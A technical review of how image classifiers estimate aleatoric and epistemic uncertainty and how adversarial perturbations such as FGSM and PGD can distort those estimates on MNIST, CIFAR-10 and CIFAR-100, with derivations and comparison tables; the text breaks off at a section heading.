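# Testing the uncertainty estimates of image classifiers under adversarial perturbation on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

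## Background: classifiers that report uncertainty, and attacks by small perturbations

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that assigns an image one label from a fixed list. Much of the research on classifiers uses small public datasets such as MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small colour photographs. Some classifiers also return a measure of uncertainty, which a person or another program can use to decide whether to act on the label. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make the classifier's output wrong. Most research on these perturbations concerns the label, but they can also corrupt the uncertainty measure, whether or not the label changes.

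### What a class probability leaves out

The last layer of an ordinary classifier produces one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Scores of 10, 2 and 1 give the first class a probability of 0.9995, as do scores of 3, −5 and −6. The probabilities must also sum to one, so a digit classifier shown a picture of a shoe still divides all the probability among the ten digits.

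Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, warned that people often mistake the softmax output for the model's confidence. They trained LeNet, an early convolutional network, on MNIST and showed it twelve images of a digit 1, each rotated further than the last. The network labelled the first five images 1, the next two 5 and the last five 7. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, ran a similar test on the same architecture. Their network classified the digit as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130, with high softmax probability for these wrong answers. The two networks made different mistakes, which suggests that predictions on images so far from the training data are partly an accident of training. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*,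 found that softmax entropy also varies between models. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes have equal shares. For the same unfamiliar image, it could be low, high or anywhere in between across models trained on the same data.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

*Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) gives the example of a digit written so carelessly that it could be a 1 or a 7. No number of additional training images would settle which digit the writer meant. This is aleatoric uncertainty (AU), which comes from the data. A person can easily read a 1 lying on its side, and a network could too if its training set had included enough rotated digits. The network's uncertainty in this case is epistemic (EU), which comes from the model's lack of knowledge and would shrink with more data.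 *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) defines the two kinds by whether additional information reduces them.

Mukhoti and colleagues tested this property directly by training networks on growing portions of a version of MNIST with extra ambiguous digits. Their measure of AU stayed roughly level as the data grew, while their measure of EU fell. However, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split between the two a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as aleatoric or epistemic depending on the class of model and the features it receives. For example, a smudge that hides a stroke at MNIST's resolution might be legible in a sharper scan.

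### How models express a lack of knowledge

A single softmax vector cannot distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty. A vector that gives 1 and 7 a probability of one half each could mean that the digit is ambiguous, or it could be the average of two networks, one confident in 1 and the other in 7. To separate these cases, a model needs information beyond that vector. Ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout, Bayesian networks and Dirichlet networks get it from a second-order distribution, which is a distribution over class-probability vectors. Distance-based networks instead use the image's position in their learned feature space.

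**Deep ensembles.** *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) trains several networks, five by default, on the same data, each with different random starting weights and a different data order. The average of their probabilities is the predictive distribution, and disagreement between the networks indicates EU. Five networks take five times as much computation as one, both to train and to classify each image.

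**Monte Carlo dropout.** Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units of a network. Gal and Ghahramani train a single network with dropout, leave dropout on at test time, pass the same image through the network many times, and treat the varying outputs as samples. They used 1,000 passes for one of their plots but found ten enough for a reasonable estimate.

**Bayesian neural networks** start with a prior distribution over the weights and use the training data to update it to a posterior. They predict by averaging the network's outputs over all possible weights, in proportion to their posterior probability. Computing this average exactly is infeasible for a network of useful size, so a common approximation, variational inference, fits a simple distribution to the posterior and samples from it. Gal and Ghahramani interpret Monte Carlo dropout as one such approximation.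 Gillis and Trappenberg point out that these approximations tend to cluster around a single solution, whereas the members of an ensemble converge to several. They consider this a reason why ensembles usually do better.

**Dirichlet networks.** A Dirichlet distribution is a distribution over probability vectors, with one positive parameter $\alpha_k$ for each of the $K$ classes. A Dirichlet network outputs these parameters in a single pass. In Sensoy and colleagues' evidential version, the network produces a non-negative amount of evidence $e_k$ for each class, and $\alpha_k = e_k + 1$. If $S$ is the sum of all the $\alpha_k$, the probability of class $k$ is $\alpha_k / S$ and the uncertainty is $K/S$. For example, if there are ten classes and the network produces 40 units of evidence for one digit and none for the rest, then $S = 50$, the digit's probability is 41/50 = 0.82, and the uncertainty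 is 10/50 = 0.2. With no evidence for any class, the uncertainty is 1. Other Dirichlet networks differ mainly in how they are trained. Prior Networks, for instance, need out-of-distribution (OOD) images, which come from sources or classes outside the classifier's task, as training examples of unfamiliar inputs.

**Distance-based networks.** *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) introduced deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), which has no second-order distribution. The network maps an image to a point in a feature space that has one centroid per class. The nearest centroid gives the label, and the distance to it gives the uncertainty. DUQ has no formal way to separate AU from EU, because an ambiguous digit between two centroids is hard to tell from an unfamiliar one far from all of them. Deep deterministic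 uncertainty (DDU), by Mukhoti and colleagues, does separate them. It measures AU by the softmax entropy and EU by how sparse the training images are around the image's point in feature space.

### Perturbation budgets and the attacker's access

An attacker who may change an image without limit can simply replace it. Tests therefore fix a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, the largest change allowed, in a stated norm. For a change $\delta$ with one entry $\delta_i$ per pixel value, the two usual norms are

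$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

An $\ell_\infty$ budget limits the change to each pixel separately and lets the attacker alter all of them. An $\ell_2$ budget limits the combined change, which the attacker can spread across many pixels or concentrate in a few. Budgets in the two norms are not directly comparable. For example, changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, is a change of 0.25 in $\ell_\infty$ and 7 in $\ell_2$. An $\ell_2$ budget of 1 would let the attacker turn one pixel from black to white or shift every pixel by about 0.036.

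The pixel scale matters just as much, since 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 is 2.55 on a scale from 0 to 255. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attacked MNIST with a budget of 0.25 on the scale from 0 to 1. They attacked CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.1, but on images already rescaled to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so 0.1 is not a tenth of the original brightness range.

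An attacker with white-box access has the network's weights and can compute how the output responds to each pixel. An attacker without it can craft the perturbation on a substitute network and hope that it transfers to the target, but this attack is usually much weaker. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) was 46% accurate against white-box attacks and 64% accurate against transferred ones.

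### FGSM and PGD

Both of the standard attacks use the gradient of a loss $L$ with respect to the image $x$, that is, the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel changes. In a label attack, which tries to change the predicted class, $L$ is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of the true label $y$. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues takes one step of full size:

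$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time. After every step a projection $\Pi$ returns the image to the allowed budget around the original:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

For a pixel with value 0.60, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.10 and a gradient of +0.7, FGSM uses only the gradient's sign and moves the pixel to 0.70 in one step. PGD with $\alpha = 0.04$ first moves it to 0.64. If the gradient stays positive, the next two steps move it to 0.68 and then to 0.72, which is outside the budget, so the projection brings it back to 0.70. If the sign flips after the first step, PGD moves the pixel back down, which FGSM cannot do because it takes only one step. In practice, PGD also keeps every pixel within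 the valid range and often starts from a random point inside the budget.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and found that nearly all the final losses were similar. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. An attacker can run the same loop with an uncertainty measure in place of $L$, either maximizing or minimizing it, but their experiments concern only the cross-entropy and so do not show that this search is equally reliable.

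### Adversarial training

The standard defence, adversarial training, generates perturbed images during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. Mądry and colleagues write it as a problem with two levels:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights $\theta$ to withstand it. This defence makes the network a good deal more robust but somewhat lowers its accuracy on clean images. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026), a network with standard adversarial training labels 85.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly when they are clean, and 54.4% under a strong PGD attack.

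This objective rewards correct labels but has no term for how uncertain the network should be when it is wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues already saw the consequence on MNIST, where training on FGSM images cut a network's error rate on such images from 89.4% to 17.9%, but its average confidence on the images it still misclassified was 81.4%.

### Two ways for uncertainty to fail

Gal and Ghahramani suggest that a post office could sort letters by machine and pass the uncertain ones to a human clerk. This is selective classification, in which the system accepts a prediction when its uncertainty is below a threshold and rejects it otherwise. An attacker can push the uncertainty on a misread digit below the threshold, so that the machine accepts the error and the letter goes to the wrong town. An attacker can also push the uncertainty on correctly read digits above the threshold, so that the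 clerk has to sort everything by hand.

*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) uses terms from computer security to describe two kinds of attack on a classifier's reported uncertainty. Over-confidence attacks lower the uncertainty and damage the system's integrity, while under-confidence attacks raise it and damage availability. Neither kind needs to change the predicted label. Over-confidence attacks do the most harm on images that the classifier already gets wrong or that belong to none of its classes.

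### Should uncertainty flag an attack or stay unmoved?

Unlike a predicted label, an uncertainty estimate cannot be checked against a known correct value. To judge whether a perturbation has damaged the estimate, we must first decide how the estimate should respond. The literature contains two conflicting expectations of this response.

On one view, uncertainty should rise on perturbed images so that the system can catch them. Smith and Gal reason that if adversarial images lie away from the natural images the network learned from, the network is extrapolating, and a good measure of EU should be high. But they also note that a label attack pushes the probability of some wrong class towards one, which lowers the entropy of the predictive distribution. EU as usually calculated cannot exceed that entropy, so a successful enough attack forces EU down too.

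Evidence is mixed on whether uncertainty reveals adversarial images. *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025) describes just one image, whose uncertainty rose under PGD from 0.222 to 2.454 at a budget of 0.02 and to 5.614 at 0.03, and the attack was not designed to evade detection. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) reports that for CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, attacked images had lower entropy than clean ones on most of 16 datasets. Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, showed that confidence and uncertainty can both look normal when the answer is wrong. Ledda and colleagues describe a defence on CIFAR-10 that used the variance across dropout passes to catch 96% of adversarial images, with 1% false alarms. An adaptive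 attack, one designed against the detector as well as the classifier, evaded it 98% of the time but needed notably large perturbations.

Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, argue instead that a small, meaningless perturbation should change neither the classifier's label nor its uncertainty, because a person shown the perturbed image would give the same answer with the same confidence. They also argue that the classifier should still treat an unfamiliar image as unfamiliar after the attack.

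The choice matters most where the label survives:

| Outcome on a perturbed image of a known class | If uncertainty should flag attacks | If label and uncertainty should stay put |
|---|---|---|
| Label right, uncertainty rises | Success: the system catches the image | Damage: the system may reject a good prediction |
| Label right, uncertainty unchanged | A missed attack, though a harmless one | Success |
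| Label wrong, uncertainty rises | Success | Damage to the label, limited if the system rejects the error |
| Label wrong, uncertainty low | Damage | Damage |

A classifier that labels every perturbed digit correctly but reports high uncertainty for all of them would get a perfect score as a detector of perturbed images and fail completely on the standard of Kopetzki and colleagues. Their standard seems better for small perturbation budgets, because an attacker can easily shut down a system that rejects every perturbed image. The standard gets harder to defend as the budget grows and the perturbation starts to hide the digit, since a person would also become less sure.

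## How aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are calculated

Researchers calculate aleatoric uncertainty (AU) and epistemic uncertainty (EU) with several formulas. These formulas use different scales and can rank the same two predictions in opposite orders.

### The entropy decomposition

The entropy of a probability vector $p$ over $K$ classes is

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k .$$

Entropy is measured in nats with the natural logarithm and in bits with the base-2 logarithm, and one bit equals 0.693 nats. The highest possible entropy for $K$ classes is $\ln K$ nats, which is 0.693 for two classes, 2.303 for the ten classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10, and 4.605 for the hundred classes of CIFAR-100.

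In an ensemble of $M$ members, member $m$ outputs the probability vector $p^{(m)}$, and the average of these vectors is the predictive distribution $\bar p$. Total uncertainty is the entropy $H(\bar p)$, and the usual measure of aleatoric uncertainty is the average entropy of the members' individual predictions. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that fixing a single model removes all uncertainty about which model is right, so any entropy left in its prediction must be aleatoric. Since the right model is unknown, the measure averages over all members.

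EU is the remainder. To see what it consists of, take the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \ln (p_k/q_k)$, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The average divergence of the members from their own mean is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sum_k p_k^{(m)} \ln \frac{p_k^{(m)}}{\bar p_k} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sum_k p_k^{(m)} \ln p_k^{(m)} - \sum_k \bar p_k \ln \bar p_k .$$

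The first term on the right is minus the average member entropy, and the second, with its sign, is $H(\bar p)$. Rearranging gives the standard decomposition:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H\big(p^{(m)}\big)}_{\text{AU}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m D\big(p^{(m)}\,\|\,\bar p\big)}_{\text{EU}}$$

EU therefore measures disagreement among the ensemble members. It is also the mutual information between the label and the choice of model, which is the average amount by which learning the right model would reduce uncertainty about the label. Monte Carlo dropout uses forward passes in place of ensemble members, and a Bayesian network uses weight samples.

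Two ensembles can have the same total uncertainty but different AU and EU. Suppose each has two members and two classes. In the first, both members predict (0.5, 0.5). In the second, one member predicts (1, 0) and the other predicts (0, 1). The average prediction is (0.5, 0.5) in both cases, so both ensembles have a total uncertainty of 0.693 nats, which is the entropy of that average. Each member of the first ensemble has an entropy of 0.693 nats, so all of the uncertainty is AU, while each member of the second has an entropy of zero, so all of it is EU. Smith and Gal find the entropy of the average unsatisfactory on its own because it doesn't distinguish these two cases.

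### Variance and maximum probability

Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, give two more decompositions with the same structure. The Brier decomposition replaces entropy with one minus the sum of squared probabilities:

$$1 - \sum_k \bar p_k^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \Big(1 - \sum_k \big(p_k^{(m)}\big)^2\Big) + \sum_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \big(p_k^{(m)} - \bar p_k\big)^2$$

The last term is the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over classes. Ledda and colleagues call this quantity predictive variance and attack it. In *Can We Trust Our Models?*, Hoarau (2026) works with two classes and counts the variance of only one, which gives half the value.

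The zero-one decomposition starts from the maximum softmax probability. If $\hat y$ is the class with the highest average probability, then

$$1 - \bar p_{\hat y} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \Big(1 - \max_k p_k^{(m)}\Big) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \Big(\max_k p_k^{(m)} - p_{\hat y}^{(m)}\Big).$$

Its EU term is zero whenever all members favour the same class, however much their probabilities differ. Adding a third ensemble to the two above makes the difference visible:

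| Members' predictions | Entropy, in nats (total = AU + EU) | Brier (total = AU + EU) | Zero-one (total = AU + EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 = 0.693 + 0 | 0.5 = 0.5 + 0 | 0.5 = 0.5 + 0 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.693 = 0 + 0.693 | 0.5 = 0 + 0.5 | 0.5 = 0 + 0.5 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) | 0.562 = 0.499 + 0.063 | 0.375 = 0.33 + 0.045 | 0.25 = 0.25 + 0 |

The software that Hofman and colleagues built, also called probly, lets users test how much this choice matters. It keeps the form of a model's output separate from the formula applied to it, so a user can change the formula without changing the trained networks. The open-source Python package works with PyTorch, scikit-learn and Flax, and converts an existing network into an ensemble, a dropout model, a Dirichlet network or one of many other kinds. According to *One Toolbox for Many Kinds of Uncertainty* (2026),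 an announcement from the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML), researchers previously had to switch between libraries and reconcile incompatible evaluations.

Hofman and colleagues compared EU formulas on CIFAR-10. They measured how often an image from CIFAR-100, which the networks had not trained on, received a higher EU than one from CIFAR-10. Chance would give 50%. A deep ensemble scored 90.1% with the entropy formula, 89.3% with Brier and 79.9% with zero-one. Monte Carlo dropout scored 83.8%, 81.6% and 60.8%. The choice of formula can also reverse the ranking of two methods. DARE, an ensemble whose training pushes its members apart, scored 87.9% with entropy, compared with 87.5% for BatchEnsemble, whose members share most of their weights. With Brier, DARE scored 79.5% and BatchEnsemble 87.0%.

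The choice of formula mattered much less in selective classification, where they ranked images by total uncertainty instead of EU. They conclude that researchers should state a benchmark's uncertainty measure as explicitly as its method. Their benchmark includes no adversarial images, so an attack could well change how the three formulas differ.

### Distance to the training data

DUQ compares an image's feature vector for class $c$, written $f_c(x)$, with that class's centroid $e_c$. If the vectors have $n$ entries and $\sigma$ is a fixed length scale, the comparison gives

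$$K_c = \exp\left(-\frac{\|f_c(x) - e_c\|_2^2}{2n\sigma^2}\right).$$

$K_c$ is 1 at the centroid and falls towards 0 with distance, so one minus the largest $K_c$ can serve as the uncertainty. Hofman and colleagues treat this as total uncertainty. At their length scale of 0.1, $K_c$ falls steeply, to 0.61 when the average squared difference per entry is 0.01 and to 0.14 when it is 0.04.

DDU fits one Gaussian distribution per class to the features of the training images. Its EU is the negative logarithm of the probability density under these Gaussians at the features of the image being classified. This number has no upper limit, and it can be negative because a density can exceed 1. Hoarau notes that distance-based and density-based measures lack a bound or a theoretical justification for their scale, but can still rank images coherently.

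### Upper and lower entropy

A credal set is another way to represent epistemic uncertainty. It is a convex set of probability vectors, meaning that it includes every mixture of the vectors in it, without ranking them by plausibility. The credal wrapper method builds one from an ordinary ensemble. It takes the lowest and highest probability that any member gives to each class, and includes every probability vector within those ranges.

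AU is the lowest entropy in the set, total uncertainty is the highest, and EU is the difference between them. For an ensemble whose two members predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4), the probability of the first class ranges from 0.6 to 0.9, and the entropy ranges from 0.325 to 0.673 nats. EU is therefore 0.348 nats, more than five times the ensemble's mutual information.

In the benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, the credal wrapper reused the deep ensemble's trained networks, so any difference in their results came from how uncertainty was calculated. On CIFAR-10, the credal wrapper scored 91.8% at recognising closely related unfamiliar images, compared with 90.1% for the deep ensemble. For more distant images, it scored 95.2%, compared with 92.8%.

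### Measures for Dirichlet networks

A Dirichlet network offers several measures without any sampling. The simplest are the total strength $S$ (the sum of the parameters $\alpha_k$), which falls as EU rises, and the ratio $K/S$, known as vacuity, which rises with it. The entropy decomposition also has a closed form. With $\bar p_k = \alpha_k/S$, and $\psi$ for the digamma function (the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function), the expected entropy is

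$$\text{AU} = \sum_k \bar p_k \big(\psi(S+1) - \psi(\alpha_k+1)\big),$$

and the mutual information is $H(\bar p)$ minus this amount. Kopetzki and colleagues mostly use a further measure, the differential entropy of the Dirichlet distribution itself:

$$\sum_k \ln\Gamma(\alpha_k) - \ln\Gamma(S) - \sum_k (\alpha_k - 1)\big(\psi(\alpha_k) - \psi(S)\big)$$

It describes how widely the distribution spreads over all possible probability vectors, and is highest when every vector is equally likely, which happens when all the parameters equal 1. For ten classes, four sets of parameters give these values:

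| Parameters | $S$ | Vacuity | Total (nats) | AU (nats) | Mutual information (nats) | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten equal to 1 (no evidence) | 10 | 1 | 2.303 | 1.929 | 0.374 | −12.8 |
| One equal to 41, nine equal to 1 | 50 | 0.2 | 0.867 | 0.791 | 0.076 | −26.2 |
| All ten equal to 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 2.303 | 2.258 | 0.044 | −19.8 |
| All ten equal to 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 2.303 | 0.847 | 1.456 | −66.1 |

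Parameters below 1 cannot occur in the evidential networks of Sensoy and colleagues, which add 1 to the evidence for each class, but they can occur in Prior Networks, which use the output directly. Small parameters concentrate the distribution on vectors that give almost all the probability to a single class. Because these vectors favour different classes so strongly, mutual information rises from 0.374 to 1.456 when all ten parameters fall from 1 to 0.1. Differential entropy falls over the same change because the distribution covers less of the space. The network would therefore appear much less sure if a test used mutual information, and much more sure if it used differential entropy.

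AU and EU also may not add up to total uncertainty when the three are calculated with different kinds of measure. For evidential networks, Hofman and colleagues use the entropy of $\bar p$ as total uncertainty and vacuity as EU. With no evidence, total uncertainty is 2.303 and EU is 1, so AU would have to be 1.303 for the sum to hold, but it is 1.929.

### Why raw values do not compare across models

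The mutual information (EU) of an ensemble with $M$ members is at most $\ln M$. Since $\bar p_k$ is an average of $M$ non-negative numbers, it is at least $p_k^{(m)}/M$ for every member, so the ratio inside each divergence is at most $M$. With the usual five members, the limit is 1.609 nats, which an ensemble reaches only if no two members give any probability to the same class. EU is also at most $\ln K$ for $K$ classes, so on CIFAR-10 it cannot exceed 2.303 nats, even with 100 dropout passes.

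The epistemic uncertainty of a five-member ensemble cannot exceed ln 5, or about 1.609 nats. If the members' average prediction on CIFAR-100 is uniform over the hundred classes, total uncertainty is 4.605 nats. At least 2.996 nats are then counted as aleatoric, even if the networks' predictions carry no information about the image's class.

Evidential networks have a far lower ceiling. Their mutual information is highest when there is no evidence at all, at 0.374 nats for ten classes and 0.418 for a hundred, and no number of classes takes it past 0.423. If an attack raised EU by 0.2 nats, it would use up 12% of the range of a five-member ensemble but 54% of the range of an evidential network on CIFAR-10. The main measures have these upper limits:

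| Measure | 10 classes | 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy, for total uncertainty or AU | 2.303 | 4.605 |
| Mutual information, five members | 1.609 | 1.609 |
| Mutual information, Dirichlet with parameters of at least 1 | 0.374 | 0.418 |
| Variance summed over classes, five members | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| One minus maximum probability | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Upper minus lower entropy | 2.303 | 4.605 |
| Vacuity, parameters of at least 1 | 1 | 1 |
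| Differential entropy of a Dirichlet distribution | −12.8 | −359.1 |
| One minus DUQ's largest kernel value | 1 | 1 |
| DDU's negative log-density | None | None |

The epistemic uncertainty of a credal set, measured as upper minus lower entropy, can exceed $\ln M$, the limit on mutual information for $M$ members. For example, if one of two members predicts (1, 0, 0) and the other predicts (0, 0.5, 0.5), the mutual information is 0.693 nats, the maximum for two members. But the credal set also contains the even split over three classes, so upper minus lower entropy is 1.099 nats.

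Dividing each value by its maximum possible value puts the measures on a common scale but does not make models comparable, because different models use different parts of that scale. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) trained a deep ensemble and a Laplace approximation to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then tested both on irregular polygons. The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian distribution around the weights of a single trained network. Its total uncertainty was about five times the ensemble's on the same images and normalised scale.

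### One name for different quantities

Several papers about attacks use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" in ways that conflict with the decomposition. Ledda and colleagues list variance as the epistemic measure and entropy as the aleatoric one. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) calls the entropy of the predictive vector a standard measure of aleatoric uncertainty. *Localized Uncertainty Attacks* (2021) instead uses entropy as a proxy for the "epistemic" uncertainty of a stochastic classifier. Kopetzki and colleagues call the averaged prediction of a Dirichlet network its aleatoric distribution, although they correctly use the entropy of that average as the total uncertainty in their formula for mutual information.

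Labelling the entropy of the average prediction as aleatoric uncertainty (AU) is harmless for a single softmax network, because there is no disagreement between members and total uncertainty equals AU. With several members the label is wrong, because this entropy includes both AU and epistemic uncertainty (EU). Suppose two members both predict (1, 0), and an attack changes one member's prediction to (0, 1). The entropy of the average rises from 0 to 0.693 nats. A paper using this label would report a rise in AU, although AU is still zero and only EU has changed. Readers comparing results therefore need to go by each paper's formula rather than its label.

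### Does mutual information measure ignorance?

Wimmer and colleagues accept the mathematics of the decomposition but doubt that its two terms measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Their main example has two classes and two learners. The first learner has no information and treats every probability of the first class, from 0 to 1, as equally plausible. The second has information that the image certainly belongs to one class, but not which one, so it considers only the probabilities 0 and 1. The first gets an EU of 0.28 bits and an AU of 0.72 bits. The second gets the maximum EU, 1 bit, even though it has more information. The paper concludes that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses, whereas EU should measure lack of knowledge. Evidential networks have the same problem, since with ten classes and no evidence, 84% of their total uncertainty counts as AU.

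Mutual information also depends on where the disagreement lies on the probability scale. If the learner considers all probabilities from 0.3 to 0.7 equally plausible, EU is 0.04 bits. If the range shifts to 0.45–0.85, EU doubles to 0.08 bits, although the range is just as wide. A perturbation could therefore change EU by moving every member's probability by the same amount.

Their other objection is to adding AU and EU to get total uncertainty. Before a learner has seen any data, its total uncertainty and its EU should both be at their maximum. If the two are measured on the same scale, AU must then be zero, even when the label is decided by a coin toss. They argue that total uncertainty minus EU is at best a lower bound on the true AU. Average member entropy is not even a lower bound, because it depends on whatever the members predict.

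Wimmer and colleagues tested these concerns on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using deep ensembles with ten members and Laplace approximations with ten samples. They first varied the training set from 1% to 100% of the available images. Additivity implies that AU should start low and climb towards its true value as the training set grows, but in three of the four combinations of method and dataset it started high and fell. They then shrank the images, in some cases to 3 × 3 pixels or fewer. AU rose as expected, but EU stayed flat and very low even as accuracy collapsed, except with the Laplace model on MNIST, where it rose at the lowest resolutions.

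These experiments cannot show whether the formula or the set of ensemble members is at fault. Ten networks with the same architecture and data may agree for poor reasons, and any measure of disagreement will then be low. Wimmer and colleagues observe that the design of the learner considerably affects the results. Mutual information remains useful for ranking, since the entropy formula worked best for detecting unfamiliar images with almost every method that Hofman and colleagues tried. The objections matter more for tests that use the split between AU and EU to diagnose the source of uncertainty, including those that rank attacks by which part they raise.

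### Proposed replacements

*Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. Using variance, the total uncertainty for class $k$ is $\bar p_k(1-\bar p_k)$, which splits into the average of $p_k^{(m)}(1-p_k^{(m)})$ (aleatoric) and the variance of $p_k^{(m)}$ (epistemic). Summing these over all classes gives the Brier decomposition again. Variance removes the dependence on location, since the ranges 0.3–0.7 and 0.45–0.85 both have a variance of 0.013. The other anomaly remains, because the learner who considers only 0 and 1 has a variance of 0.25, while the fully ignorant one has only 0.083.

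Upper minus lower entropy comes closer to what Wimmer and colleagues ask for. The ignorant learner's credal set contains every probability from 0 to 1, so its EU is maximal and its AU is zero, which makes sense if AU is read as a lower bound. The learner who considers only 0 and 1 gets the same values, because a convex set must include everything in between. However, the measure is sensitive to outliers, since a single outlying member can widen the whole set. A variant called credal ensembling can discard the members furthest from the average.

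Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* that when ensemble members differ only in their random starting weights, their disagreement mainly reflects how sensitive training is to chance. CreDRO, the method they propose, instead trains each member on a different share of each batch, keeping the images with the highest loss. By default, the shares are evenly spaced from half the batch to the whole batch. The members therefore represent different guesses about how far future images will differ from the training set. In their tests, CreDRO recognised unfamiliar images better than a standard deep ensemble and earlier credal methods.

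Measures of disagreement between ensemble members cannot detect an error that all the members share. Hoarau discusses a decomposition of EU into variance and bias. An ensemble can estimate the variance but not the bias, because the true probabilities are unknown. Critics have therefore called leading methods for estimating EU fundamentally incomplete. Hoarau replies that the variance can be trustworthy if it matches the typical squared error of the individual predictions, a form of second-order calibration. The two positions are compatible, since the variance can be right on average even if it doesn't show which images have a large bias. However, the match is an average over ordinary images, so it may not hold for an image that an attacker has chosen.

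### Can a network learn its own EU from labels?

*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) raises a separate objection to Dirichlet networks. A training image's label is evidence about the class probabilities, but it gives no target for how widely the network's Dirichlet distribution should spread over possible class probabilities, so the loss function has to determine the spread.

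The loss of Sensoy and colleagues shows the difficulty. It is the expected squared error between the label $y$, written as a vector with a 1 for the true class, and a probability vector drawn from the Dirichlet distribution:

$$\sum_k (y_k - \bar p_k)^2 + \sum_k \frac{\bar p_k(1-\bar p_k)}{S+1}$$

Suppose a digit could belong to either of two classes, and the network correctly gives (0.5, 0.5). With no evidence, $S = 2$ and the loss is 0.667. If the probabilities stay the same, the loss drops to 0.524 at $S = 20$ and 0.502 at $S = 200$. More evidence therefore lowers the loss, whether the network has seen ten such digits or ten thousand. Sensoy and colleagues counteract this with a penalty on evidence for the wrong classes, but the reported EU then depends on the penalty's weight, which the designer picks. Hofman and colleagues set the final weight to 1 on CIFAR-10 and to 0.01 on ImageNet,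 a much larger collection of photographs.

Jürgens and colleagues (2024) compared the EU of evidential networks with a reference, which Wang and colleagues describe as the spread of predictions across many freshly drawn training sets. The evidential networks' confidence bounds differed substantially from this reference.

The 2026 benchmark gives little support to the idea that a Dirichlet network's uncertainty score may rank images well even if its absolute size means little. On CIFAR-10, the evidential network scored 86.1% on closely related unfamiliar images, compared with 87.2% for an ordinary softmax network and 90.1% for the deep ensemble. Kopetzki and colleagues do cite strong earlier results for Dirichlet networks at recognising unfamiliar images. Ensemble distribution distillation supplies the missing target by fitting a Dirichlet network to the predictions of an ensemble's members,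 so the network has examples of disagreement to learn from. However, the ensemble must be trained first, and the network's EU can be only as informative as the ensemble's.

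## What MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 can each show

Most tests of uncertainty under attack use MNIST, CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, because networks train on them quickly and there are many earlier results to compare with. The three datasets differ in image size, number of classes and label quality, so the same change in uncertainty can mean different things on each.

### Images, labels and label errors

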